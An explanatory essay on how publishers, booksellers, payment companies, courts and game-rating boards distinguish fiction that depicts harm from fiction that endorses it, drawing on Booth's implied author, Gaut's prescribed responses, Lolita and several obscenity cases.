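# How Content Rules Distinguish Depicting Harm from Endorsing It in Creative Writing

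## What separates depicting harm from endorsing it?

Publishers, booksellers, game ratings boards, fan-fiction archives and AI companies all have rules about harmful material in fiction. Many of these rules allow a story to show murder, abuse or hatred but not to promote them. Applying such a rule means deciding what a piece of writing contains, which is usually easy, and what attitude it takes to its contents, a question literary critics and philosophers have studied for decades. Most of them were not writing about content rules, but their vocabulary fits the problem well.

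Depiction means showing or describing a harmful act or view, whatever attitude the work takes to it. Endorsement means presenting such an act or view as good, justified or worth imitating. A work's stance is its overall attitude to what it depicts, which may differ from the attitude of anyone who speaks in it. Many rules also use "glorification" for endorsement that makes harm look admirable or attractive. A detective novel depicts murder, usually without endorsing it. *Triumph of the Will*, Leni Riefenstahl's 1935 film of a Nazi party rally, endorses what it depicts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Criticism of Art*, following the philosopher Mary Devereaux, describes the film's central vision as the glorification of Hitler and his regime. Riefenstahl achieved this largely through staging and camera work, with almost no commentary.

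A book has no opinions, so "the novel endorses murder" is shorthand. Explaining what it means takes care, because several people seem to be speaking at once in any story.

### Character, narrator, implied author, real author

When a sentence in a novel praises cruelty, the praise may come from a character or from the narrator, who may also be a character. It may reflect the real author's views, or it may reflect what critics call the implied author, meaning the outlook that a reader infers from the whole work.

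The American critic Wayne Booth (1961) introduced the term "implied author" in *The Rhetoric of Fiction*, where he argued that a novelist cannot be neutral. A writer who never comments still chooses who speaks, what happens to whom and which scenes the reader sees in full. From those choices, readers build a picture of the person who would make them, whom Booth calls "the sum of his own choices". One writer can create several such pictures. Booth's example is Henry Fielding, whose implied author seems absorbed in public corruption in *Jonathan Wild*, relaxed and facetious in *Tom Jones*, and rather solemn in *Amelia*.

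An implied author's views can differ greatly from the real author's. According to The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Implied Author* (2013), Tolstoy's late works carry his ideas further than Tolstoy himself believed them, while Dostoevsky's late novels display a deep understanding of ideologies that he attacked fiercely as a journalist. People who complain about fiction often overlook such distinctions. A reader who quotes a villain's line as proof of what a book teaches is treating a character as the implied author. A reader who finishes a repellent first-person novel and concludes that the novelist must be dangerous is treating the narrator as the implied author, and the implied author as the real one.

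The theorist Mieke Bal objected that the concept of the implied author appeared to give critics a convenient way to condemn a text without condemning its author, or the reverse. Tom Kindt and Hans-Harald Müller objected that neither Booth nor any later user of the term had shown how to identify the implied author of a given text. The Living Handbook of Narratology acknowledges the force of these objections but keeps the term for want of a better one. The lack of an agreed procedure is a bigger problem for an institution with a rule against endorsement than for critics, because its reviewers must identify the implied author quickly and consistently with one another.

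Booth's other lasting idea, the unreliable narrator, explains how a work's stance can oppose every sentence in it. For Booth, a narrator is unreliable when what he says or does departs from the work's norms. Such narrators occasionally lie, but more often they are mistaken about themselves. Huckleberry Finn thinks that he is wicked, and Mark Twain lets the reader see that he is good. A novelist can also do the reverse and let the reader see the faults of a narrator who thinks highly of himself.

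Readers can recognize such a narrator by several signs, which Dan Shen (2011) reports in *Unreliability* from the narratologist Shlomith Rimmon-Kenan. The narrator's views may conflict with the facts of the story, events may turn out differently from his earlier account, other characters may consistently see things differently, or his own language may contradict itself. Only the last sign can appear within a single speech, so the reader needs more of the book to notice the others.

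### One boast in three places

Consider a short monologue, which contains no violence and no method:

> They sent forty men to look for me, and I gave two of them directions. I sat at the mayor's table the same week. I carried a wreath to the funeral, and the family thanked me for it. You call it a crime because you could not have done it. I slept well that night, and I have slept well ever since.

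On its own, this passage is only a murderer's boast. Some readers will take it at face value, since no other voice contradicts it. Others will suspect a man who insists so much on how well he sleeps. Both groups are guessing, because the page depicts a killer's pride but contains too little to show how a larger work would treat it.

The same monologue could appear in the second chapter of a novel. In the ninth, the speaker's landlady tells the police that he paced until dawn all that winter. The mayor vaguely remembers him as a waiter who spilled the soup. The part about the wreath is true, and the victim's mother has her own chapter, where she recalls how kind she thought he was. By the end, the boast reads as evidence against the man who made it, even though the novelist has not changed a word of the speech or added a sentence saying that murder is wrong.

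Finally, a pamphleteer might print the monologue under a photograph of a man convicted of a real killing, call the man a hero in the heading, and ask in the last line who will be next. He would be endorsing murder, even if he had copied the whole speech from the novel.

The words are identical in all three places, so something other than the words must separate the novel from the pamphlet. A reviewer who sees only an extract cannot find that difference by reading more closely.

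### The responses a work invites

In *The Ethical Criticism of Art* (1998), the philosopher Berys Gaut argues that a work presents events for its audience to imagine and "prescribes" responses to them, and that the prescribed responses show the work's attitude. The loud, atonal music in a horror film prescribes fear, and *Jane Eyre* prescribes wanting things to go well for Jane. A poem can therefore describe Satan, and even fascinate its readers with him, without endorsing evil. But the Marquis de Sade's *Juliette* endorses the evil it depicts, because it invites readers to find sexual torture arousing, admirable and funny.

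Gaut uses this claim in an argument about artistic value. If a work invites an unethical response, readers have reason to withhold it. The work then fails in one of its aims, which Gaut counts as an artistic flaw. Other philosophers reject this conclusion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Anderson and Jeffrey Dean accept that people can judge artworks morally but deny that a moral defect is ever an artistic one. This dispute matters little for content rules, which rely only on the earlier claim that invited responses reveal a stance. Gaut does not claim that immoral art makes its audience worse, and draws no conclusion about censorship. Whether a story's attitude changes its effects on people is a separate, empirical question.

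*Fatal prescription*, a later article on Gaut's argument, contends that the word "prescribe" is ambiguous and in one sense means merely trying to produce a response. A novelist may try to produce a response in order to turn the reader against it afterwards. If trying were enough for endorsement, a novel that charms its readers into liking a murderer and then makes them ashamed of it would count as endorsing murder. A reviewer who follows Gaut should probably ask which responses the work still supports at its end.

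### *Lolita*

Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955) tests all of this. Its narrator, Humbert Humbert, takes custody of twelve-year-old Dolores Haze after her mother's death and sexually abuses her. He tells the story wittily and at length as a great, doomed love, and no other narrator corrects him.

Most critics think Lolita works against its narrator. One critic, quoted by the Nabokov Society (2018), argues that Nabokov invites good readers to respond to Humbert's perspective and then reject it. An essay in Numéro Cinq (2013), answering Cossack protesters who had objected to the book, argues that nobody can read Humbert's pathology as a recommendation without seriously distorting the text. The novel contains good evidence for this view. Late in the book, Humbert himself writes that a maniac deprived a child of her childhood, and that nothing can stop this from mattering.

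Even able readers have misread *Lolita* or been unsure how to read it. Booth records that the editor of *The New Republic* attacked the novel in 1958 as though it defended Humbert's conduct, and that Lionel Trilling, one of the most respected American critics of the time, could not decide whether Humbert's final self-condemnation was serious or ironic. Booth thought *The New Republic* had misread the book, but wished he could think it equally mistaken about the likely effect on most readers. He explained the problem through Nabokov's technique, which gives Humbert "full and unlimited control of the rhetorical resources". The reader lives through Humbert's so-called paradise in scene after scene, whereas Humbert's repentance is presented as a statement. Literariness' *Key Theories of Wayne C. Booth* (2017) summarises Booth's general account of such failures: readers misjudge their distance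 from a narrator because nothing warns them of irony, because the work's norms are too subtle or private to infer, or because a vivid inside view of a mind crowds out judgment. *Lolita* gives readers such a view of Humbert's mind.

Whether a work seems to endorse harm also depends on the reader. Shen quotes the narratologist Ansgar Nünning's remark that a pederast would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*. In Shen's view, such a reader has misread the book, because the work's norms, not the reader's, set the standard. That seems right as an account of what the novel means, but it does little to reassure anyone worried about what such a reader will do with it.

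Booth took that worry seriously, and his book contains one of the better literary cases for strictness. He thought an author has an obligation to be as clear as possible about the work's moral position. A friend of his had used Aldous Huxley's satires as pornography throughout adolescence and missed the satire. Booth also quotes Thomas Hardy's opposing view that a novel justifies its existence if it injures a dozen weak minds but braces the normal ones. Booth was uneasy with this reasoning, since a novel might instead injure many readers and brace only a few. But he was addressing novelists about their craft, and an obligation to write clearly does not by itself give a bookseller or a software company the authority to enforce it.

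### Disclaimers, and works with no single stance

An author's explicit disapproval is some evidence that a work doesn't endorse the harm it depicts, but it doesn't settle the question. In his postscript to *Lolita*, Nabokov wrote of Humbert that "there are many things, besides nymphets, in which I disagree with him". The statement is true, but a writer who shared Humbert's tastes would say the same thing. It also tells us about the real author's views, while the question is whether the work endorses the harm.

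Gaut distinguishes the attitude a work really expresses from the one it claims to express. A novel may claim to condemn the sexual acts it describes but dwell on them in a prying way that invites titillation, and the manner of description then counts for more than the claim. Booth reached a similar verdict on Louis-Ferdinand Céline's *Journey to the End of the Night* (1932), whose narrator despises nearly everyone he meets. Céline opens with a note that everything in the book is imaginary, but Booth found little in the novel itself to separate the narrator's contempt from Céline's, and he did not accept the excuse that a character was speaking. He may have been too hard on Céline, as he half admits, but his test is sound because it judges the distance between narrator and work by the text itself rather than by a disclaimer. The test also protects writers, since a novel can thoroughly condemn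 its murderer without a disclaimer or a punished villain, as the one with the landlady does.

Sometimes a work has no single attitude toward the harm it depicts. The Living Handbook of Narratology describes *The Brothers Karamazov* as a novel with a split implied author, one half of which builds a defence of God while the other quietly undermines it. Trilling counted the uncertain tone of *Lolita* among its attractions. Even Booth, who was impatient with critics who praise ambiguity for its own sake, did not think every ambiguity was a fault. Reviewers who must decide whether such a work approves or disapproves of the harm will give an answer, but they may well disagree with each other.

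A simpler problem is that no one can judge an unfinished work's stance from the whole, because the whole doesn't exist yet. In a serial on its third chapter, or a draft written scene by scene, the novelist may not yet know whether the landlady will turn the murderer in.

### What a rule can turn on

An institution can examine at least three things besides stance, and changes in the surrounding work affect them differently.

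| | The boast alone | In the novel | In the pamphlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A killer's pride | A killer's pride | A killer's pride |
| Level of detail | No method, no injuries | The same | The same |
| Stance | Unknown | Against him | For him |
| Real-world use | None apparent | None apparent | Praise for an actual killing and a call for another |

A subject-based rule applies to a work because of what it contains, regardless of the work's stance. For example, "No sexual content involving children" applies equally to a novel that condemns abuse and one that celebrates it. Ignoring stance is the main drawback of such a rule and also its main attraction. Reviewers can apply the rule without interpreting the narration, they will usually agree with each other, and a famous novelist gets no more benefit of the doubt than an unknown one. A stance-based rule depends on whether a work approves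 of what it contains, so it allows *Lolita* if the reviewer interprets the novel correctly.

An institution may also consider the level of detail. It may permit a story to depict a murder but object to four pages on the wounds. Detail can bear on stance, as Gaut's example of the prying novel shows, but a rule can also limit detail directly, regardless of why the author included it.

Real-world use covers text that does something outside the story. If a character recites working instructions for a bomb, the reader has those instructions, even if the character is a villain who dies in the last chapter. If someone writes a story in which a named neighbour is murdered and posts it through that neighbour's door, the story is a threat. The strict position is strongest here, because the fictional frame does not reduce the harm. The category is narrow, though, because most dark fiction, like the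 murderer's monologue, contains no instructions that anyone could follow.

An institution can combine these tests. If a work fails them, the institution can add a content label instead of removing the work. A content label is a rating, tag or warning that tells readers what a work contains.

### Quotation, and errors by machine

The use–mention distinction, from the philosophy of language, seems to settle the matter. Using words means asserting them as one's own, while mentioning them means quoting or discussing them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A person who says that bananas have a peel uses the word, and a person who says that "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. The distinction also applies to whole claims. Someone who writes that a vaccine is an experimental gene therapy uses the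 phrase, and someone who writes that this claim is inaccurate mentions it, although the two posts share most of their words.

A novelist who writes a killer's boast is doing something close to mentioning the boast rather than making it. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a first-person novel is in effect one long quotation without quotation marks, which the reader has to supply, and partly because people can quote words they approve of. A pamphlet that prints the same monologue in quotation marks and attributes it to someone else is, in the strict sense, mentioning the words, but it can still praise them. A reviewer can therefore use the distinction between using and mentioning words to identify whose words they are, but not to determine what the person quoting them thinks.

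The problem becomes more pressing when software does the reviewing. A moderation classifier is a program that assigns text to categories of prohibited or sensitive content, usually with a score, and an institution decides what happens above a given score. A refusal is an AI model's decision not to write or continue what a user asked for. The model makes this decision before the text exists, when there is often even less of the work to judge. Both can make two kinds of error. A false positive is permitted work that a person or program flags, refuses or removes as a violation. A false negative is work that breaks a rule and gets through.

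A classifier enforcing a rule against endorsing murder can't distinguish the novel from the pamphlet if it sees only the monologue, because the text is the same in both. It will either wrongly flag the novel or miss the pamphlet. A better classifier would have the same problem, because the missing information is in the rest of each work. How well programs do with that context is an empirical question.

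The number of errors also depends on the rule. Under a subject-based rule, which bans killers' boasts whatever the author's stance, flagging the novel is correct. An institution that replaces a stance-based rule with a subject-based one can therefore report fewer false positives while still removing the novelist's chapter.

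## How do publishers and booksellers judge dark fiction?

Publishers can turn down any novel they dislike, and booksellers can refuse to stock it. Neither may sell work that breaks the criminal law, and for fiction the main legal risk has long been obscenity. Prosecutors could once ask for a conviction based on a novel's worst page, but American and British courts now have to judge the whole book.

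### The American test

The current American test for obscenity comes from the US Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a case about a California man who mailed unsolicited brochures for illustrated sex books. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion set out three conditions that a work must meet before a state can treat it as obscene.

The first condition is that an ordinary person, judging by local standards, would think that the work, "taken as a whole", appeals to prurient interest, which California law defined as a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion. One lurid chapter doesn't meet this condition unless the rest of the novel is much the same. The second is that the work depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and that state law specifically defines that conduct. This condition omits the words "taken as a whole", so a single scene might be enough.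 The third is that the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A novel with such value is therefore not obscene, however offensive its scenes are.

Burger chose the word "serious" carefully. An earlier test had protected any book that wasn't "utterly without redeeming social value", and he thought prosecutors could almost never prove that a book had none. But he didn't want a token gesture to save a worthless book, and repeated an earlier remark that a quotation from Voltaire on the flyleaf would not be enough. Booth took much the same view of the note at the front of Céline's novel.

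In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), decided the same day, the US Supreme Court considered a book without pictures. The owner of the Peek-A-Boo Bookstore in Los Angeles had sold an undercover policeman a plain-covered paperback called *Suite 69* after reading him a sample paragraph. Burger held that words alone can be obscene. The trial jury had heard the entire book read aloud, but this did not help the bookseller because the book was almost entirely about sex. Burger remarked that a reader could sample every fifth, tenth or twentieth page and find the same thing. His argument for strictness, which still has supporters, was that books pass from hand to hand and reach the young, and that a state need not wait for scientific proof of harm before it acts. The Court nevertheless sent the case back for California's judges to apply the new test, and Burger noted that since 1957 it had held books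 obscene in only one other case.

None of the three conditions concerns a work's stance, and the US Constitution makes it very hard for a government to add one that does. A New York law barred films that presented sexual immorality as desirable or acceptable, and officials used it to refuse a licence to a French film of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* for presenting adultery that way. In 1959 the Supreme Court overturned the refusal because New York was suppressing an idea. A state law against novels that glorify murder would meet the same objection. But the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so a bookseller can adopt such a rule.

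Burger also confined obscenity to sexual conduct, so a gory murder can't make a novel obscene in the United States. For violence in games, players and parents rely on age ratings instead. This broad protection is one reason the Archive of Our Own, a large American fan-fiction site, can host stories that commercial shops refuse.

### Lady Chatterley and the public good

British law gives more weight to a book's effect on its readers. Under the *Obscene Publications Act 1959*, an article is obscene if its effect, taken as a whole, would tend to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to read it. Ormerod and Laird (2021) explain in *Obscene communication and publication offences* that a novel counts as one item, so a jury must judge all of it. A magazine counts as several items, and one obscene item makes the whole issue obscene. One obscene story could presumably make an anthology obscene in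 the same way.

An obscene book can still be lawful in Britain. The UK Parliament included a defence for publications that serve the public good because they are "in the interests of science, literature, art or learning", or of other matters of general concern, and it allowed experts to give evidence on a work's merits. The jury first decides whether the prosecution has proved beyond reasonable doubt that the book is obscene. If it has, the publisher must show that publication is, on balance, justified. The jury then weighs how many readers the book might corrupt, how badly and in what way, against its literary, sociological or ethical merit. In the United States, a fine novel's merit means that it is not obscene in the first place.

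Penguin Books tested the new Act in 1960 by preparing to publish the uncut text of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's novel about a married woman's affair with her husband's gamekeeper. Penguin's *The book that changed Britain* (2020) says the prosecution counted the four-letter words for the jury. The prosecutor, Mervyn Griffith-Jones, also asked the jurors whether they would wish their wives or servants to read the book. According to MoneyWeek's *2 November 1960*, he picked out passages to illustrate its depravity, while the jurors received the whole novel and had to read it in the jury room.

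The defence denied that the book was obscene but concentrated on its merit. *The Chatterley trial 60 years on* (Bibbings, 2020) recounts that the defence called 35 witnesses, including authors, academics, clergy and a headmaster, while the prosecution called one. The jury acquitted Penguin unanimously after three hours. Jurors give no reasons, so nobody knows whether they thought the novel was harmless or harmful but worth publishing.

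Penguin slightly overstates the verdict's effect when it writes that prosecuting a work of literary merit for obscenity became impossible. A jury later convicted the publishers of Hubert Selby Jr's *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, although they won on appeal. The defence in that case argued that a book may describe vice so revoltingly that it puts readers off, and so doesn't tend to corrupt them. British courts have also applied the opposite reasoning. In a 1965 case that Ormerod and Laird discuss, judges held that a book's favourable account of drug-taking could be obscene because it might tempt readers to experiment.

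In Britain, a work's stance therefore matters only as a clue to its effect on readers. The author's private intentions don't matter, because a jury may consider the author's purpose only as it appears in the book, which in Booth's terms means the implied author's purpose. Ormerod and Laird are unhappy with the implications of the drug case, and ask why praise of alcohol or tobacco can't be obscene if praise of drugs can. They conclude that the answer depends on how strongly the judge and jury happen to disapprove of the conduct.

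Some critics think the Act is much too weak. Edwards, in *Pornography*, argued that it had failed to stop a rise in violent material, and objected that prosecutors would not charge the publishers of Bret Easton Ellis's *American Psycho* or Sade's *Juliette*. The prosecutors saw no reasonable prospect of a conviction. Gaut chose *Juliette* as a clear case of endorsing evil, so a prosecutor could agree with his whole analysis and still not expect to convict the book's publisher.

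### An Australian prosecution

Judging a book as a whole doesn't always help its author. In February 2026 a court in western Sydney found Lauren Mastrosa, a marketing executive for a Christian charity, guilty of producing, possessing and disseminating child abuse material. The material was *Daddy's Little Toy*, a 210-page novel she wrote under the name Tori Woods. Its main character is an eighteen-year-old woman who role-plays as a toddler with her father's best friend, including during sex. Bolza reports in *Author horrified toddler taboo book seen as pedophilic* that Mastrosa responded to the charges by saying the novel showed role-play between adults.

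1News' *Sydney author penned 'offensive' child abuse novel, court finds* (2026) reports that the magistrate, Bree Chisholm, read the entire book and rejected this defence. The novel repeatedly gave the woman's age as eighteen, but Chisholm found that it implied the character was a child because she spoke and behaved like a small child, including in the sexual scenes. This left the reader picturing a man's sexual activity with a young child, which was what the law prohibited. Chisholm concluded that a reasonable reader would find the book "undeniably offensive".

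Chisholm's decision was mainly about the novel's subject: she had to decide whom it described, regardless of whether it portrayed the man approvingly. Checking the character's stated age wasn't enough, so she had to interpret the text by comparing what the author claimed about the character with how the author wrote her. Subject-based rules are easier to apply than stance-based ones, but a rule about children in sexual scenes still requires judgment when a character's stated age conflicts with how she is described.

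Chisholm sentenced Mastrosa on 28 April 2026, according to 1News' *Sydney ex-charity staffer spared jail over child abuse fiction*. Mastrosa received a conviction and an 18-month community corrections order, which she serves outside prison. Bolza, in *Gasps as ex-charity worker avoids jail over abuse book*, adds that she will spend eight years on the Child Protection Register. The maximum penalty was ten years in prison. Mastrosa's barrister argued that she had meant to write an erotic book, that the characters were fictional and that destroying the copies had removed any risk. The prosecutor replied that the novel normalised child abuse and fuelled the market for it. Only 21 advance readers had received the book, but Chisholm gave great weight to deterring others and to the months Mastrosa had spent writing the scenes. Mastrosa could appeal.

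A local court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this one has no bearing on novels about murder, but it shows how much the result can depend on the country. New South Wales law tells a court to consider literary merit when it decides whether material is offensive but, unlike Britain's obscenity law, doesn't make merit a separate defence. In the United States, a prosecutor would have had to prove that the same purely written novel was obscene, including that it lacked serious value.

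### How a trade publisher decides

Very few manuscripts raise a serious question of criminal law. For the rest, trade publishers, which sell to the general public through bookshops, rely mostly on their editors' judgment. They don't usually have a written rule about endorsing harm, and they can manage without one because a person reads each book.

The process normally starts with an editor, who often receives the manuscript from a literary agent. An editor who wants to buy it reads it through and argues for it at a meeting with sales and publicity colleagues. They may have no moral objection to a repellent narrator but doubt that anyone will pay to read 300 pages narrated by him. Once the publisher has bought the book, the editor and the author may work on it together for months. Suppose the novel is the one with the murderer's boast in its second chapter. The editor has also read the ninth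 chapter and knows what the landlady told the police. If the boast still seems too seductive, the editor can ask the author what she intended and suggest bringing the landlady in earlier, whereas a bookshop reviewer or a filter can only accept or reject the text.

Lawyers also review some books, mainly for defamation, invasion of privacy and breach of copyright, and for obscenity or child abuse material where the contents call for it. These checks concern the book's subject and its consequences outside the story, so a lawyer will care much more about whether readers could recognise the murderer as a real person than about whether the novel portrays him as admirable. Authors usually have to promise in their contracts that the book is lawful.

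A publisher may also hire a sensitivity reader, usually a freelancer with first-hand knowledge of a particular group or experience, to comment on how the book portrays it. The reader may point out a factual mistake or a stereotype that the author hadn't noticed. She may also apply the distinction between character and implied author by asking whether a bigoted remark belongs to the character or has slipped into the narration. Critics object that one reader can't speak for a whole group. They also say that, although the advice isn't binding, a nervous publisher may treat it as an instruction and make a cruel character milder than the story needs. Whether that happens depends a good deal on the editor.

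One publisher's refusal rarely ends a book's chances, because another publisher can take it. Simon & Schuster cancelled *American Psycho* in November 1990, shortly before publication, after an outcry over its scenes of violence against women. Vintage bought the same text and published it the following year, a few months later than originally planned.

### Withdrawn books

More recent withdrawals have often followed complaints on social media. In its 2023 report *Booklash*, PEN America, a writers' organisation that campaigns for free expression, argued that publishers and authors were withdrawing books in response to online outrage and increasingly treating books that offend people as dangerous. It wanted critics to remain free to attack a book as fiercely as they liked, but it wanted publishers to keep the book on sale so that readers could decide for themselves.

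Elizabeth Gilbert's case supports this view. In June 2023 she indefinitely postponed her novel *The Snow Forest* after many Ukrainian readers objected to releasing a book set in Russia while Russia was at war with their country. The novel was months from publication, so almost none of the people complaining could have read it. They were objecting to its setting and timing, and could not have been judging its stance.

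In 2019 Kosoko Jackson withdrew *A Place for Wolves*, a young-adult novel about two American boys who fall in love during the Kosovo war. Some critics who had read advance copies complained that he had used real people's suffering as scenery for a romance. Amélie Wen Zhao postponed her fantasy novel *Blood Heir* the same year after criticism of its treatment of slavery, then revised it and published it that November.

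A defender of withdrawal can fairly say that advance copies exist to find problems before publication, and that an author who comes to agree with her critics is entitled to act on it. A publisher also has no duty to sell a book it now thinks is wrong, and its freedom to decline is part of free expression. These arguments are good when the author has had time to think and the critics have read the book, but much weaker when the publisher is simply frightened. Outsiders can seldom tell the difference, because frightened authors and persuaded ones issue much the same statement.

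### What self-publishing services prohibit

Self-publishing services receive too many manuscripts to give each one an editor, so they have to depend on written rules and software. A founder of Draft2Digital, which distributes books to many online shops, told the authors' association ALLi (2025) that in some months the company has rejected more than 70% of the titles submitted. Most of the rejected titles were AI-generated spam.

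The best-known rule is that of Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), the service through which authors publish their own books on Amazon. Nearly all of it is in one sentence of Amazon KDP's *Content Guidelines*, which bars hate speech and any book that "promotes the abuse or sexual exploitation of children, contains pornography, glorifies rape or pedophilia" or advocates terrorism. A book may therefore contain rape if it doesn't glorify it, but may not contain pornography at all. The page defines none of these terms. The same sentence also bars other material that Amazon considers inappropriate or offensive, so Amazon may still reject a book that satisfies every specific rule.

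Two other large ebook shops, Google Play Books and Kobo, use a similar mixture. Google allows exceptions to its policies for artistic, educational and other reasons, but Kobo's October 2023 policy lists no artistic exception.

| Service | Operative words | What the rule concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon KDP | "glorifies rape or pedophilia" | Stance |
| Amazon KDP | "contains pornography" | Subject |
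| Google | "promotes hate, violence, or genocide" | Stance |
| Google | "depicting extreme sexual acts" | Subject |
| Google | "extremely graphically violent" | Level of detail |
| Kobo | "portrays or contains direct or indirect references to" incest, sexual violence and other acts | Subject |
| Kobo | "directly or indirectly promotes hate" | Stance |

*Lolita* shows how much the wording matters. Amazon's rule allows the novel if the reviewer agrees with most critics that it doesn't glorify Humbert. Google's reviewer could also cite its artistic value. Kobo's reviewer would find it harder to approve because it contains references to pedophilia. The novel may still be allowed, since Kobo's rule is about "adult or explicit content". But an author who read the phrase about indirect references literally would hesitate to submit a novel about a survivor of rape.

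All three companies consider a book's stance mainly when judging hatred and political violence. They mostly judge sexual content by its subject, with the notable exception of Amazon's rule on rape. None of them specifically prohibits glorifying an ordinary murder, so the novelist with the boastful killer faces little risk under these rules, even if the novelist admires him. Regina Kammer, a romance author whom ALLi interviewed, complained that shops have no filters for violence, even extreme violence, comparable to those for sex.

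Draft2Digital asks authors to certify that their erotic books avoid a list of themes. According to ALLi, the list covers underage characters, incest, bestiality, and rape or doubtful consent "framed for titillation". The last item depends on the response a scene invites, which was Gaut's test, so it doesn't fit neatly under subject or stance. It allows a novelist to write about rape if readers aren't meant to enjoy it.

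Amazon's *Content Guidelines for Books* justify the company's leniency on the grounds that access to the written word is important, even when some people find the content objectionable. Amazon is stricter with other goods, barring products that "promote, incite, or glorify" hatred or violence, as well as listings that graphically portray violence, whatever their purpose. A poster of a violent scene can therefore break a rule that a novel containing the same scene would not.

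How these rules work in practice is harder to establish. Amazon KDP uses machine learning, other automation and human reviewers, and lets authors appeal against a removal. Google also combines software with trained staff, and normally accepts one appeal for each decision. Neither company promises to read a whole book before removing it, so an author whose villain is exposed in the last chapter can't be sure that anyone read that far.

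A bookseller can also hide a book while keeping it on sale. Authors call Amazon's version "the dungeon". According to ALLi, Amazon attaches an internal "Adult" flag to some titles, which then appear in ordinary search results only if a customer turns on a setting that is off by default. Amazon publishes no list of what triggers the flag. Authors suspect cover art, certain keywords and the phrase "content warning", and many now write "content notes" instead. If they are right about the phrase, warning readers can get a book hidden. Amazon flagged one of Kammer's books in 2013 for nudity on the cover, although the first edition had carried the same cover since 2009 without trouble.

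### Payment companies

Even a bookseller with generous rules depends on the companies that handle its payments. A card payment usually passes through a processor such as PayPal or Stripe, a bank that acts for the shop, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. Any of them can refuse to deal with the shop. A shop that loses its processor can't sell even the books the processor accepts, so it has a strong reason to remove whatever the processor objects to.

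In February 2012, PayPal told Smashwords, a distributor of self-published ebooks, to remove erotic fiction featuring rape, incest or bestiality or lose its account. Smashwords's founder, Mark Coker, asked his authors to comply while he negotiated. PayPal said that such books often included pictures and sometimes blurred the line between fiction and fact. Free-expression groups objected that the company was banning lawful novels because of their subjects. In March, PayPal gave way on most of this. It said it would focus on books with potentially illegal images, leave text-only books alone, and consider individual titles instead of whole categories. For the images, it adopted a standard close to the *Miller* test, the American legal definition of obscenity, including the condition that a work lack serious value.

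A similar dispute arose over games in July 2025. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, published an open letter to payment companies about games on Steam, the largest shop for computer games, and itch.io, a smaller one popular with independent developers. The group objected to games that featured rape, incest and child sexual abuse, some of which invited the player to commit the abuse. It argued that such games make violence against women seem normal and that payment companies profit from them. The companies do profit, but the claim that the games make violence seem normal needs separate evidence about their effects.

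Valve, which owns Steam, removed some adult games and added a rule against content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks and banks. The rule did not list those standards, so developers couldn't tell from it what to leave out. Itch.io went further and temporarily hid all its adult games from search and browsing. It said it had to act quickly to keep its ability to take payments, and it began restoring free adult games about a week later. ALLi reports that itch.io later admitted the sweep had caught far more than pornography, including merely suggestive games and queer-themed ones.

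The companies disagreed in public about who was responsible. ALLi says the card networks pressured the two shops. Mastercard denied this on 1 August 2025, saying that it had not evaluated any game or required any restriction, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had never spoken to it directly, but that processors and banks had cited a Mastercard rule about transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts can be true, because a bank can interpret a network's general rule cautiously and a shop can then remove a game that nobody at the network, the bank or the shop has played.

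The Mastercard rule covers material that is patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value, and its examples include non-consensual sex and bestiality. The wording is very close to *Miller*. But in an obscenity trial, a jury sees the whole work, both sides can call witnesses, and a higher court can review the result. A bank that receives a complaint about a game has no such procedure, and little reason to defend a product that earns it a few cents. In practice, the examples are likely to work as a list of forbidden subjects.

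Payment companies handle too many products to judge the artistic merit of each one, and a rule about subject at least treats famous and unknown authors alike. A private company may also reasonably decline to make money from a game about rape. However, only a few companies process most card payments. An author whom Simon & Schuster rejects can try Vintage, but when the large processors all refuse the same subject, even a shop that wants to sell the work can't easily do so.

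According to ALLi, the card networks had not directly targeted book retailers as of July 2026. But payment processors had changed what authors could sell elsewhere. Gumroad, where authors and artists sell directly to customers, banned sexually explicit work in March 2024 with about a day's notice, citing pressure from Stripe and PayPal. Ream, a subscription site for serial fiction, negotiated an agreement under which Stripe processes payments for erotic literature. Ream still bars incest, bestiality, necrophilia and snuff, and treats rape written for titillation as a grey area.

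In May 2026 Kickstarter, where authors raise money for new books, tried to define which sexual content it would accept. Under pressure from Stripe, it allowed romance and "spicy" literature but barred work "created for sexual pleasure", a distinction that many erotic novelists would struggle to apply to their own books. After a week of protest, it returned to its older, vaguer rule against pornographic or illegal content, but warned authors that Stripe could still freeze a campaign's money even if Kickstarter's rules allowed the work.

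## Do game ratings depend on what a game endorses?

A publisher can sell a novel without an age rating but needs one to release a game on the major consoles. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which the games industry founded in 1994, rates games in North America. Another industry body, Pan-European Game Information (PEGI), covers most of Europe, and Germany has its own board, the USK. Australia has a government Classification Board.

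All four boards mostly issue content labels, so if a board misjudges a game's stance, the game usually loses some younger players rather than its whole audience. But the Australian board can refuse to classify a game, which makes it illegal to sell there, and a German court can ban a game for glorifying violence. In both countries, a ban can depend on whether the game rewards or approves of harm.

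### What a reward reveals

A reader has to infer a novel's stance from what happens in it and how the author tells it. A game offers further evidence of its stance through the player actions that its designers require, allow, reward or penalize.

Suppose a studio turns the novel about the boastful murderer into a game. If the player earns 500 coins for each murder and nothing for sparing anyone, the studio has given her a reason to kill, however often the characters talk about the sanctity of life. Two reviewers who disagree about the dialogue will still agree that the game rewards murder. In Gaut's terms, the coins are better evidence of which responses the work invites than a disclaimer on the title screen, because they encourage the player to look forward to the next murder.

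Still, a reward shows only that an act is a good move in the game. Chess rewards players for sacrificing pawns at the right moment, but nobody takes this as a recommendation to sacrifice real soldiers. A game can also require an act without endorsing it. In the war game *Spec Ops: The Line* (2012), the player can't continue without firing white phosphorus at an enemy camp, and then has to walk among the civilians she has burned. The designers forced her to commit the atrocity so that she would feel sick about it.

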